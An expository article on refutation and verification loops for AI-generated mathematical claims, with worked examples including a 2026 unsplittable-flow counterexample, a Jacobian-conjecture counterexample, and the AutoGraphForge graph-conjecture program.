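# Refutation and verification loops for AI-generated research claims

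## What it means to test a claim by trying to refute it

A refutation loop is a cycle in which a system proposes a claim, tries to refute it, and then rejects, repairs or passes it on depending on the result. The idea is far older than computers. Mathematicians look for exceptions to their own conjectures, and experimenters look for data that would disprove a hypothesis. In 2025 and 2026 it became an engineering problem. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write conjectures, derivations and whole proofs faster than people can check them, and their wrong formulas read as fluently as their right ones. The mathematician Terence Tao told the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that mathematics could go from having too few proofs to having too many, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians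 have mixed feelings*.

Researchers build attempts at refutation into the system. A program searches for counterexamples, compares a formula with brute-force computation or redoes the algebra, and only claims that pass go on to a human reader or a proof checker. The verifier in such a loop is the program, proof checker, second model or person that judges the claim. The clearest examples come from mathematics, where claims are exact. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes mathematical research itself as a cycle of discovery, proof and refutation.

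### Why one failure outweighs any number of passes

Most claims worth testing are general, meaning they assert that every object of some kind, such as every whole number, network, or polynomial map, has some property. A single counterexample, an object that satisfies the claim's hypotheses but violates its conclusion, is enough to prove the claim false. Testing individual cases can't prove a claim true if it covers infinitely many, because even after a million passed tests, infinitely many cases remain untested and an exception may be among them.

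Suppose someone claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upward. The first three values are 41, 43 and 47, all prime, and the claim passes forty tests in a row. But at n = 40 the value is 1,681, which is 41 × 41, and this refutes the claim. Before that test, the claim was a survivor, which means a claim that no test has refuted so far but that may still be false.

The same example is enough to walk through the basic loop:

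1. Propose. A person or a model states the claim precisely enough that it could fail.
2. Attack. A program tries values of n and looks for one where the result has a factor.
3. Repair or reject. The failure at n = 40 rules out the general claim. A weaker one remains: the value is prime for n from 0 to 39.
4. Prove. The weaker claim covers forty cases, and checking all forty is a proof. A repaired claim that still covered infinitely many cases would need an argument.

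A system can always repair a claim by excluding its counterexamples, but the repaired claim may be true and uninteresting. "Prime for n from 0 to 39" is nearly such a claim.

### The kinds of check

The attack and proof steps rely mostly on six kinds of check, and passing some of them is much stronger evidence for a claim than passing others.

| Check | What the verifier does | What a pass establishes |
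|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive enumeration | Goes through every case up to a stated size | The claim holds for those cases |
| Randomized test | Draws inputs at random from a stated distribution | Failures are probably rare under that distribution |
| Numerical check | Compares a formula or inequality with computed values at chosen points or small cases | Agreement at those points, to the precision of the arithmetic |
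| Symbolic check | Tests an equation or a derivation step by exact algebra in a computer algebra system | The step holds, under the system's assumptions about the variables |
| Solver | Searches for values that meet the hypotheses and violate the conclusion | No counterexample exists in the encoded range, if the search runs to its end |
| Lean proof | Checks every step of a formal proof mechanically | The formal statement follows from the axioms |

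A numerical check can pass a false claim if its precision is too low. For example, e raised to the power π√163 differs from the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744 by less than a trillionth, so a program that works with the usual sixteen digits would pass the false claim that they are equal. Symbolic checks can also go wrong. Replacing √(x²) with x is correct only where x is not negative, but whether a computer algebra system accepts the step depends on what the user declared about x.

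A solver can search for a counterexample to a claim. The user enters the hypotheses and the negation of the conclusion, often as a long list of conditions on true-or-false variables. A solver for conditions of this kind is called a SAT solver, short for satisfiability. If the solver finds values that meet all the conditions, those values are a counterexample. If it shows that none exist, the claim holds for every case in the encoding, which nearly always covers a finite range. The Decoder mentions an April 2026 result in Ramsey theory, a branch of combinatorics, for which a Carnegie Mellon University team combined SAT solvers, code generated by language models and formal proof verification.

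Enumeration and search on a large scale are the business of programs such as AutoGraphForge, which conjectures about graphs and hunts for counterexamples.

### Lean, its kernel and "sorry"

Lean is a formal language and proof assistant in which people or models write statements and proofs as code. Its kernel, a small core program, checks each finished proof step by step and accepts or rejects it. A reader who trusts the kernel therefore doesn't need to trust the language model that may have written the proof, or the tools that assembled it, which may contain bugs. This holds even for proofs that are thousands of lines long. Refuting a claim in Lean works the same way, except that the system proves the claim's negation, usually by supplying a counterexample and checking it.

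Two lines of Lean show a finished proof and an unfinished one:

```
theorem four : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
theorem five : 2 + 2 = 5 := sorry
```

In the first line, `rfl` is the proof that both sides compute to the same value. In the second, `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean accepts it with a warning so that authors can sketch a long argument first and fill the gaps later. Until they do, later theorems can build on the false line. A Lean command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and any `sorry` it relies on, even indirectly, appears in that list. A loop that counts compilation as success without running this command can accept an empty proof.

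Most mathematics exists only in prose and must be translated into a formal language before the kernel can check it. Autoformalization is the machine translation of a statement or proof from ordinary mathematical prose into such a language. Chen and Jiang write that the kernel verifies completed proofs "in an indisputable manner", but that verdict applies only to the formal statement. If the translator dropped a condition, the result is a misformalization, a formal statement whose meaning differs from the original's, and the kernel cannot detect the error.

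### A delivery network with eight cases

Two refutations from July 2026 show that a good counterexample can take little work to verify. The simpler one concerns a source that must send goods to several destinations along one-way links, each with a cost per unit. A split plan may divide a delivery among several routes, while an unsplit plan must send each delivery along one route. Dinitz, Garg and Goemans proved in 1999 that one can convert any split plan into an unsplit one without increasing the load on any link by more than the size of the largest delivery. Goemans conjectured that one can always do this without raising the total cost.

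Later work proved the conjecture for special cases, including the case where each delivery size divides the next larger one. On 22 July 2026, Dmitry Rybin announced a counterexample, a network of seven nodes and nine links found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro. *Goemans's Unsplittable-Flow Conjecture* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reproduces his four prompts. The prompts contain no mathematics beyond the name of the conjecture and a request for a structured example, and in the last one he tells the model to stop offering partial results.

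The source is s, the destinations are t₁, t₂ and t₃, and u, v and w are junctions. Each delivery has one route with a paid link and one free route:

| Delivery | Size | Paid route (cost per unit) | Free route | Split plan: paid / free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | 15 | s→t₁ (2) | s→u→v→t₁ | 10 / 5 |
| t₂ | 10 | s→t₂ (3) | s→u→v→w→t₂ | 6 / 4 |
| t₃ | 15 | s→u→t₃ (2) | s→u→v→w→t₃ | 10 / 5 |

The split plan costs 2·10 + 3·6 + 2·10 = 58. It puts 24 units on the link s→u, 14 on u→v and 9 on v→w. The largest delivery is 15, so an acceptable unsplit plan may put at most 39, 29 and 24 units on those links. With two routes for each of three deliveries there are eight unsplit plans:

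| Deliveries on their free route | Load on s→u, u→v, v→w | Cost | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 15, 0, 0 | 90 | yes |
| t₁ | 30, 15, 0 | 60 | yes |
| t₂ | 25, 10, 10 | 60 | yes |
| t₃ | 15, 15, 15 | 60 | yes |
| t₁ and t₂ | 40, 25, 10 | 30 | no, 40 exceeds 39 |
| t₁ and t₃ | 30, 30, 15 | 30 | no, 30 exceeds 29 |
| t₂ and t₃ | 25, 25, 25 | 30 | no, 25 exceeds 24 |
| all three | 40, 40, 25 | 0 | no, all three links exceed their limits |

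Every plan cheaper than 60 overloads a link by at least one unit, and 60 is more than 58. These two facts are enough to refute the claim, regardless of how the model arrived at the network or whether its reasoning was sound.

The network was hard to find. Ge and colleagues read the public record of the conversation as showing a broad computer search that rejected thousands of candidates before finding this one. That search was itself a refutation loop, with the conjecture as the claim being tested. They also calculated that, even with the right layout of nodes and links and a restricted search over costs, only about one part in 1.2 million of the normalized range of numerical settings gives a counterexample.

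### A polynomial map with three points on one image

The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, is older and much better known. It concerns maps that take n numbers to n numbers by polynomial formulas. At each point, such a map has a Jacobian determinant, a number computed from the partial derivatives that measures how the map stretches and orients space nearby. If the determinant is not zero at a point, the map can be undone near that point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, a single polynomial map undoes the original everywhere. According to SciTechDaily, the mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner were among those who published proofs with subtle errors.

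On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic and at Harvard, posted a formula on the social network X. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) quotes the opening of the post: "hello there the jacobian conjecture is false". The map sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

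F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A verifier has two things to establish: that the determinant is constant and not zero, and that two different points have the same image, since no map can send one image back to two places. The second is arithmetic. At (0, 0, −1/4) nearly every term vanishes and the image is (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2) we have xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, and

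F₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

F₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

F₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The point (−1, 3/2, 13/2) has the same image again, so three points share it.

For the determinant one can write out the nine partial derivatives and multiply, which is dull but safe. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, gives a shorter way. Determinants multiply when one map follows another, so it is enough to build F out of simple steps. Put u = 1 + xy, g = 2 − 3xy − x²z and w = gu. Expanding the brackets confirms that F₃ = C, F₂ = P/C and F₁ = Q/C², where C = gx, P = 2g + 4w − 3w² and Q = gw + w² − w³. The steps and their determinants are then:

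| Step | Determinant |
|---|---|
| (x, y, z) to (x, xy, x²z) | x³ |
| on to (x, g, u) | 1 |
| on to (x, g, w) | g |
| on to (C, P, Q) | 2g² |
| on to (C, P/C, Q/C²) | 1/(g³x³) |
| reverse the order of the three components | −1 |

Every x and g cancels, so the product is −2. The calculation divides by x and g, so it holds only where both are nonzero. But the determinant is a polynomial, so equalling −2 at all those points means it equals −2 everywhere.

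Tao's blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026) explains why the counterexample's formula looks like a miracle at first sight. More than a thousand coefficients of the determinant have to vanish, and a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao thought brute force was unlikely to find such a map, though checking this one takes a few minutes.

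The map refutes the conjecture in three dimensions and in every higher dimension, because it can be extended by leaving the extra coordinates unchanged. *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026) notes that the conjecture is still open in two dimensions. It has long survived testing there, and Gao cites a verification by Moh for all maps of degree up to 100. The delivery network has similar limits, and it does not affect the 1999 theorem, which gives no guarantee about cost.

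### Independent checks

An independent check shares no code, model, or assumptions with whatever produced the claim. If a model derives a formula and then writes the test for it, a single misunderstanding can put the same error into both, so their agreement is weak evidence that the formula is correct. Outsiders checked both July refutations within days.

Afrasyab (2026), in *Independence-System Realisations in Single-Source Unsplittable Flow*, took only the list of links, deliveries and costs from Rybin's announcement. A separate program worked out every possible route from that list, so that a route missing from the announcement would not be missed, and checked all eight plans in exact fractions. Afrasyab explicitly rests the refutation on this audit, not on the authority of the announcement. For a larger network of Afrasyab's own, with 59,049 unsplit plans, Afrasyab also gave the checking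 program deliberately damaged versions and confirmed that it rejected them. This test takes little effort and is useful because a verifier that accepts everything appears to work until it is given a wrong input.

A third check used Isabelle, a proof assistant with its own kernel. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, defined polynomials and their derivatives inside Isabelle and imported no results from a computer algebra system. They proved that these formal derivatives agree with the ordinary derivatives of calculus, that the determinant is −2 at every point, that the three points are distinct and share an image, and that no polynomial inverse exists. The entry is dated 21 July, two days after the post. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also verified the delivery network in *A Formal Counterexample to the Cost-Preserving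 Single-Source Unsplittable Flow Conjecture* (2026).

A check can also be independent because it uses a different argument. A former student of Arno van den Essen pointed out to him that the third component of Alpöge's map factors as x(2 − 3xy − x²z). No component of an invertible polynomial map can factor like that, so once the determinant is known to be constant, the map refutes the conjecture without the three points. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, van den Essen (2026) then derives essentially the same map by hand. He starts from a third component that factors and chooses the other two so that the unwanted coefficients of the determinant cancel one after another.

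A model does not test a claim by recalling what it has learned about it. Shortly after the announcement of a counterexample, Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, asked Claude whether mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample. The formula for the counterexample was already public, and a few lines of arithmetic would have confirmed it.

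### A refutation that needs a proof

Some general claims cannot be refuted by a single example. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among N points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows barely faster than N: for any fixed ε above zero, however small, it stays below N to the power 1 + ε once N is large enough. No arrangement of a thousand points can contradict this, however many such pairs it contains, because "large enough" may begin beyond a thousand. Refuting the conjecture requires an infinite family of arrangements and a proof that, for some fixed ε, the number of pairs keeps exceeding the bound as N grows.

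An OpenAI model produced such a family in May 2026 by mapping lattices in high-dimensional spaces to the plane. The gain in the exponent is about 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸, according to the Mathematical Association of America's *ai solves an 80 year old erdos problem*. N would need roughly 5 × 10³⁶ digits before a gain of that size doubled the count. Checking the result by computing examples is therefore infeasible, and the verifier has to follow the argument. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that OpenAI privately asked a group of mathematicians, including Timothy Gowers, Daniel Litt and Will Sawin, to do this. They confirmed the result, and Sawin soon improved on it. Outside experts saw only an edited version of the model's chain of reasoning, which limits what they can learn about how it searched but doesn't weaken the proof, which they could read in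 full.

Checking a claim that an AI has disproved a conjecture can take a few minutes of arithmetic or weeks of expert reading.

### How much a passed test is worth

When an attempt to refute a claim fails, the loop is left with an unrefuted claim and the number of tests it has passed. That number has a precise meaning in two situations.

The first is random sampling. Suppose a claim fails on a share p of all inputs, weighted by their probability under the test distribution. Then N independent random tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/N. So if N random tests produce no failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/N. For a thousand tests, that is 0.3%.

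For a product that has to work most of the time, 0.3% may be good enough. It settles little for a general claim in mathematics, which is false if the failure rate is anything above zero. In the delivery network, if random settings on Rybin's layout hit a counterexample once in 1.2 million draws, a thousand draws would have a less than 0.1% chance of finding one, and a 95% chance would take about 3.6 million draws. Even these odds depend on testing the right layout, since random tests on a layout with no counterexample would always pass.

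Polynomial identities are a far better case for random testing. Suppose someone claims that two polynomial expressions are equal and they are not. Their difference is then a nonzero polynomial of degree d. In one variable it has at most d roots, so a test point chosen at random from many more than d values is unlikely to be a root. The Schwartz-Zippel lemma extends this to any number of variables. If each coordinate of the test point is drawn independently and uniformly from a finite set S of |S| numbers, the chance that the difference is zero at that point, so that the test misses the error, is at most d/|S|. For degree 20 and a million possible values, this bound is 0.00002, and testing a second independent point squares it.

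Alpöge's determinant is an example. The three components have degrees 7, 6 and 4, and differentiation lowers each by one, so the determinant has degree at most 6 + 5 + 3 = 14. If it were not constantly −2, a single evaluation at a random point with coordinates from a set of a million whole numbers would fail to reveal this with a probability of at most 0.000014. The arithmetic must be exact, in whole numbers or fractions, because rounding can hide a small difference or create a false one. The points must also be random for the bound to hold, because a determinant that is not constant may still equal −2 at convenient points such as those with coordinates 0 and 1.

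The lemma works because a false identity between polynomials fails almost everywhere. But a false general claim about whole numbers or graphs can hold in every case a computer has checked and fail in the next one, and no formula converts the number of passed tests into a bound on the risk that the claim is false.

George Pólya's 1919 conjecture is the standard example of a false claim that can pass hundreds of millions of tests. Pólya conjectured that, for every n from 2 upward, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counted with repetition (12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that the conjecture is false, without finding a specific counterexample. In 1980 Minoru Tanaka showed that the smallest counterexample is n = 906,150,257, so a program that tested every n up to 900 million would have found none.

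## AutoGraphForge, a program that conjectures about graphs and hunts for counterexamples

A graph consists of vertices, usually drawn as dots, and edges that each join two vertices. Graph theorists describe graphs by invariants, numbers that don't depend on how the graph is drawn or its vertices are labeled. For example, the independence number α is the size of the largest set of vertices with no edge between any two of them, and the matching number ν is the size of the largest set of edges in which no two share a vertex. Much of graph theory consists of inequalities between invariants. These suit a refutation loop because each is a general claim that a program can test on any one graph by computing two numbers.

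Programs have proposed such inequalities for forty years, starting with Siemion Fajtlowicz's Graffiti. Its successors include Ermelinda DeLaViña's Graffiti.pc and Randy Davila's TxGraffiti. These programs keep a table of graphs with their invariants and look for inequalities that hold in every row. Some of the conjectures have been proved, and people or machines have found counterexamples to others. In 1986, Paul Erdős, Michael Saks and Vera Sós proved Graffiti's conjecture that the radius of a connected graph, the smallest number of steps within which some vertex can reach all the others, is at most α.

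*AutoGraphForge* (Pastorek, 2026) uses Davila's newest generator, Graffiti3, to produce conjectures without a language model. The program tests each conjecture on several hundred thousand graphs, then uses search algorithms to look for counterexamples, and feeds every counterexample back to Graffiti3.

### From a table of graphs to a conjecture

The conjectures come from a small table that began with 337 graphs from the TxGraffiti package. For each graph, the program computes up to 59 invariants: 45 numbers and 14 yes-or-no properties, such as whether the graph has no triangles. If each graph's numbers are treated as the coordinates of a point, a linear inequality holds for the whole table when all the points lie on one side of a flat boundary. Infinitely many inequalities hold, because a boundary can always be moved further out, so the generator looks for boundaries that touch at least one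 point, where the inequality is an equality. The generator can also combine invariants using products, ratios, square roots and logarithms. A separate routine, Sophie, proposes implications of the form "every graph with properties P and Q also has property I".

Three rules from the Graffiti line of programs filter and rank the conjectures. The Dalmatian rule drops a conjecture if an accepted one is never weaker and sometimes stronger. The Morgan rule drops a bound for a narrow class of graphs when the same bound holds for a wider class. The Touch rule ranks the remaining conjectures by the number of graphs for which the bound is an equality.

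The program then compares each linear conjecture with a list of 559 known relations. Suppose the conjecture is f ≤ R, and known theorems bound the same invariant f by B₁, B₂ and so on. Any weighted average of the known bounds, with non-negative weights wⱼ that add up to 1, is also a valid bound. The conjecture therefore adds nothing if, for some choice of weights,

R − Σ wⱼBⱼ ≥ 0 for every graph.

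A linear-programming solver looks for weights that make the left side a sum of terms that cannot be negative. Each term is a non-negative multiple of the amount by which an invariant exceeds its known lower bound, a multiple of an expression that always equals zero, or a non-negative constant.

An example is the conjecture κ ≤ ½δ + ½λ, where κ is the number of vertices one must delete to disconnect the graph, λ is the corresponding number of edges, and δ is the smallest number of edges at any vertex. Hassler Whitney proved in 1932 that κ ≤ λ ≤ δ. Giving the bounds κ ≤ δ and κ ≤ λ a weight of ½ each and adding them produces exactly the conjecture, so the program sets it aside as known. When the solver finds no suitable weights, a conjecture may still follow from known theorems by a less direct route.

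### The margin of a graph

All the search algorithms work with one number. For a conjecture f ≤ R, the margin of a graph G is

margin(G) = f(G) − R(G).

The margin is positive exactly when f(G) is larger than R(G), meaning that G refutes the conjecture. For an implication, Pastorek defines the margin to be positive exactly when a graph satisfies the hypothesis but not the conclusion.

Pastorek gives α ≤ ν as an example of the inequalities such programs propose. The star with three leaves (a central vertex joined to three others, with no further edges) is a counterexample. The three leaves form an independent set, so α = 3. Every edge uses the centre, so no two edges can belong to the same matching and ν = 1. The inequality therefore fails by a margin of 3 − 1 = 2.

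The star now joins the table, so in the next round the generator can no longer propose α ≤ ν for all graphs. It can still propose the inequality for a class that excludes the star, such as the regular graphs, in which every vertex has the same number of edges, r. The inequality is true for these graphs when r is at least 1. Any k vertices of an independent set have rk edges in total, and each vertex at the other end receives at most r of them, so the k vertices have at least k neighbours. By Hall's marriage theorem, one can then pair each vertex of a largest independent set with a different neighbour, which gives a matching of size α.

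### The order of attack

AutoGraphForge first checks each conjecture against a stored collection of 348,207 graphs. The collection includes all 273,192 connected graphs with two to nine vertices, 28,859 graphs from the House of Graphs, an online database of graphs of mathematical interest, and 46,156 from special families. The program then tries graphs from further families, such as barbells, lollipops and spiders, and from four random models. Only conjectures that pass all these checks go on to the search algorithms, which look for new counterexamples with 10 to 100 vertices.

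| Method | How it looks for a positive margin |
|---|---|
| Solver encoding | Turns each possible edge into a true-or-false variable and passes the conditions for a counterexample to the solver Z3 |
| Cross-entropy | Keeps a probability for each edge, draws a batch of graphs, and shifts the probabilities towards the graphs with the largest margins |
| Variable-neighbourhood search | Changes one edge at a time while the margin rises, and changes several at random when it stops rising |
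| Monte Carlo tree search | Builds a tree of edge changes and divides its effort between promising branches and neglected ones |
| Simulated annealing | Makes random edge changes and often accepts unhelpful ones early in the run, but rarely later |
| Reinforcement learning | Trains a neural network to choose edges, with a higher reward the closer the graph comes to refuting the claim |

Several of these methods use random jumps because a search that accepts only improvements can get stuck, even on a claim as simple as α ≤ ν. Suppose the claim covers only connected graphs and the search starts from the path a–b–c–d, where α and ν are both 2 and the margin is 0. Adding any of the three missing edges leaves the margin at 0, and removing any edge disconnects the graph, so the search stops at the path. But adding the edge b–d and then removing c–d produces the star, which has a margin of 2.

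### What the attack refuted

Pastorek first ran a single round as a baseline, starting from a table that had grown to 1,554 graphs. The round produced 3,959 candidates, and the attack refuted 1,249 of them (32%). Extremal families accounted for 865 of the refutations, random graphs for 217 and the House of Graphs for 161, which leaves about six for all the search algorithms together.

This number is small partly because the algorithms were run only on the roughly 2,700 candidates that every less computationally demanding test had failed to refute. They also ran with untuned default settings. In the main run they again found few counterexamples, between 1 and 22 per round, but Pastorek warns that a single run of randomized searchers does not show how well the methods work in general.

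For the main run, Pastorek divided the 45 numerical invariants alphabetically into five blocks of nine. Each block went to a separate partition, which generated bounds on those nine invariants and kept its own copy of the table. All five copies started with the same 2,860 graphs. A partition stopped when a round added no new counterexample to its table, a state Pastorek calls a fixed point.

| Invariants in the partition | New counterexamples in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Later rounds | Survivors |
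|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebraic connectivity to diameter | 793 | 164 | 21 | 12 | 0 | 1,762 |
| Domination number to maximum degree | 499 | 56 | 11 | 24 | 25 | 1,438 |
| Minimum maximal matching to residue | 494 | 39 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1,815 |
| Roman domination to total domination | 562 | 66 | 11 | 6 | 0 | 1,345 |
| Total zero forcing to zero forcing | 580 | 48 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1,921 |

The yield fell steeply after the first round, and four of the partitions stopped at round 5. The partition that began with the domination number continued to round 9 because a late group of counterexamples appeared in round 4. Stopping it after round 3 because the count was falling would have left 49 counterexamples undiscovered.

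### A fixed point that depended on where the program had looked

Together the five partitions ended with 8,281 surviving conjectures. Pastorek then merged the results and tested each partition's survivors on the counterexamples from the other four. This refuted 1,413 of them, or 17%. Removing 346 duplicates left 6,522.

All 1,413 of those false conjectures had survived a loop that had reached its fixed point. The extra test was also small. The five partitions added 3,425 graphs to their tables in total, so each partition's survivors can have been tested on at most about 2,900 graphs that were new to its table, less than 1% of the size of the stored collection they had already passed.

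This is probably because a search follows the margin of the claim it is trying to refute, so partitions with different claims arrive at different graphs. All five partitions used the same stored collection, so the graphs that refuted the 1,413 claims must either have come from outside it, through the random models, the parametric families or the searchers, or have been in it without some of their invariants until another partition computed them. A fixed point therefore means only that the current generator no longer produces anything the current tests can refute. The figure of 6,522 was taken right after the merge, and more partitions with different targets might well lower it again.

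### Five ways a conjecturing program fails

Pastorek lists five failures that users of such programs soon run into. A conjecture can hold on every graph in the data but be false in general, and the counterexample hunt addresses this failure. A conjecture can also be a "monster", a bound with so many terms and constants that it merely fits the table. Pastorek's example is α ≤ 0.31Δ + 0.42ν − 0.07m + 1.8, where Δ is the largest number of edges at any vertex and m is the number of edges in the graph. New graphs tend to refute such bounds because only the old table supports the constants.

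More attacks do not help when a conjecture is true but already known, or true but trivial, because no counterexample exists. To see how common this was, Pastorek examined the 100 survivors with the highest touch counts and classified them with a script:

| Category | Number |
|---|---|
| Known relation that the novelty filter recognizes | 49 |
| Follows from a stronger survivor | 2 |
| Contains a condition that does no work | 1 |
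| Promising, for all graphs | 28 |
| Promising, for one class of graphs | 20 |

"Promising" here means only that Pastorek knows of no reason to call the conjecture trivial or false. The script has no category for "probably false" because all 100 conjectures had passed every test, so any such label would have been a guess. Inspection by hand showed that many of the supposedly novel survivors were trivial. One was that a graph with radius at most k is connected, which is true because the program defines the radius only for connected graphs.

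The audit is also hard to reconcile with other figures in the paper. Pastorek reports 33 rediscoveries among the survivors of the whole run, but 49 in this sample of 100. Pastorek also writes that almost no novel survivor applies to all graphs, but counts 28 that do. The categories are therefore rough, but about half of the highest-ranked survivors were of no interest to a mathematician, and this could not be predicted from the number of graphs they had passed.

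The fifth failure is a false counterexample. When a program appears to refute a well-established conjecture, the usual cause is a bug in the code that computes an invariant. Pastorek describes this as a general hazard, not as something that happened in these runs. Suppose a routine computes ν by taking edges greedily. On the path a–b–c–d, it might take the middle edge first, find that no other edge fits, and return 1 instead of 2.

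The path is bipartite, meaning its vertices fall into two groups and every edge runs from one group to the other. Dénes Kőnig proved in 1931 that in every bipartite graph ν equals the vertex-cover number τ, the smallest number of vertices that together touch every edge. For this path τ is 2, so with the faulty value of ν the program would compute a margin of 2 − 1 = 1 for the claim τ ≤ ν and report a counterexample to Kőnig's theorem.

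An apparent refutation of a famous theorem makes people look for a bug. The same error might go unnoticed if it removed a true but obscure conjecture, and the faulty row would then distort the next round of conjectures. An error that made ν too large would hide real counterexamples without any sign that something was wrong.

Pastorek guards against this with independent checks. Before each run, a test on sample graphs compares GraphCalc, the package that computes the invariants, with routines from another package, NetworkX. Pastorek also compared GraphCalc's values for 2,500 graphs with those in the House of Graphs and found no mismatch. This comparison covered eleven numerical invariants, including α and ν, and some yes-or-no properties.

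It did not cover the zero-forcing number, which appears in many of the survivors. This is the smallest number of vertices one can colour at the start so that the colour spreads to the whole graph. At each step, a coloured vertex with exactly one uncoloured neighbour colours that neighbour. A bug in the code for an unusual invariant like this one is harder to catch because fewer people have written code for it.

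### Two survivors with short proofs

Two of the survivors show what the loop can produce at its best. They compare the edge-cover number ec, the smallest number of edges that touch every vertex, with the annihilation number a. To find a, list the numbers of edges at each vertex from smallest to largest and add them up from the start. The annihilation number is how many one can add before the sum exceeds m, the number of edges in the graph. The two conjectures point in opposite directions:

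- In a bipartite graph, ec ≤ a.
- In a regular graph, a ≤ ec.

Both proofs use Tibor Gallai's theorem that α + τ = n and ν + ec = n in a graph with n vertices, none of them isolated. In a bipartite graph, Kőnig's theorem gives ν = τ, so ec = α. The remaining step is to prove Ryan Pepper's bound, α ≤ a. Each edge touches at most one vertex of an independent set, so the edge counts of the vertices in a largest independent set add up to at most m. The α smallest edge counts in the graph therefore also add up to at most m, so a is at least α.

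In a regular graph with r edges at each vertex, m = rn/2. The sum of k edge counts is rk, which is at most m as long as k ≤ n/2, so a is n/2 rounded down. A matching uses two vertices per edge, so ν is at most n/2 and ec = n − ν is at least n/2. This proves the second inequality.

Neither result was in the list of 559 relations, although both follow from classical results in a few steps. Pastorek does not claim that either is a deep theorem.

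The proving stage has hardly begun for the other survivors. The program translates each conjecture into Lean using a fixed table of names, without a language model, and Pastorek checked the definitions of the invariants and a sample of the translations by hand. So far a prover model, OProver-32B, has proved two deliberately trivial inequalities, and Lean's kernel accepted the proofs. Pastorek has not yet evaluated the provers on the survivors. He expects this stage to be the hardest, partly because such models' training data contains little about invariants like the zero-forcing number. There is no estimate yet of how many of the 6,522 are true.

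### An opponent that chooses the data

AutoGraphForge runs the same set of tests on every conjecture. In *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead train an opponent alongside the conjecturing program. They built their model at the University of Cambridge and based its design on the history of Euler's polyhedron formula.

In 1758 Leonhard Euler conjectured that every polyhedron with V vertices, E edges and F faces satisfies V − E + F = 2. A cube does, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a picture frame built from four bars with square cross-sections has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0 and refutes the conjecture. The repaired formula for ordinary polyhedra is V − E + F = 2 − 2g, where g is the number of holes. Mathematicians did not make "hole" precise until the end of the nineteenth century, and that work led to homology,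 an algebraic method of describing the shape of a space. They had needed a new concept to deal with the counterexample, and Aggarwal and colleagues wanted to know whether a machine could also get from one to the other.

Their system has two agents. The Conjecturing agent fits formulas to data about surfaces made of triangles, such as spheres and doughnut-shaped tori. It receives each surface as two matrices that record how vertices, edges and triangles fit together. The Skeptical agent sets the weight of each surface, so it can show mainly spheres at first and bring in tori later. Hand-written code translates each formula into Lean, where a prover tries to prove it. A proof ends the episode and gives the Conjecturing agent a large reward and the Skeptical agent an equally large penalty, so the Skeptical agent learns to prevent early, trivial successes.

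Nobody gave the system the quantity V − E + F, which mathematicians write as χ, or the quantity b₁ from homology, which is twice the number of holes for a surface such as a torus. The experiment measured how often they appeared in the statements that the system proved:

| Version of the system | Proved statements that use χ or b₁ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 12.72% | 9.83 to 16.83 |
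| No reward for provability | 7.02% | 5.23 to 8.86 |
| No Skeptical agent | 5.90% | 3.52 to 8.87 |
| Conjecturing agent alone, without training | 0% | not applicable |

Removing the opponent cut the share by more than half, and the intervals for the full system and the version without the opponent do not overlap. The full system also produced statements that connect the two quantities, which was the goal. Because the percentages cover only statements with a proof, this is evidence that opposition helps a system find a good concept, but not that it helps to catch false claims. Aggarwal and colleagues also acknowledge that presenting surfaces as matrices was itself a historical breakthrough, and the system was given it.

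### Referees for conjectures in prose

Graph inequalities and matrix formulas translate directly into code, but most research conjectures exist only in prose, and for many of them nobody can write a margin function. In those cases, the verifier is usually another language model with access to papers and a computer, much like the model reviewers that check proofs.

Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar (2026), in *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*, use referee agents to check conjectures. Another agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, first reads a published paper and proposes one new conjecture that builds on it. The referee is instructed that "the burden of proof is on the conjecture". It can call a conjecture plausible only if it lists the special cases it checked and what it found in each, and wrong only if it has a counterexample or a contradiction with a known result. Before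 calling a conjecture difficult, it must try to settle it and record where the attempt got stuck. If the evidence is missing, the referee must answer that it cannot assess the point.

Referees can raise false objections too, so a model from a different family checks every serious one. The conjecture fails only if this second model upholds an objection that defeats it. A mistaken objection, like a bug in the code that computes an invariant, could wrongly reject a conjecture. The second check guards against this, but the two models may still share a misunderstanding.

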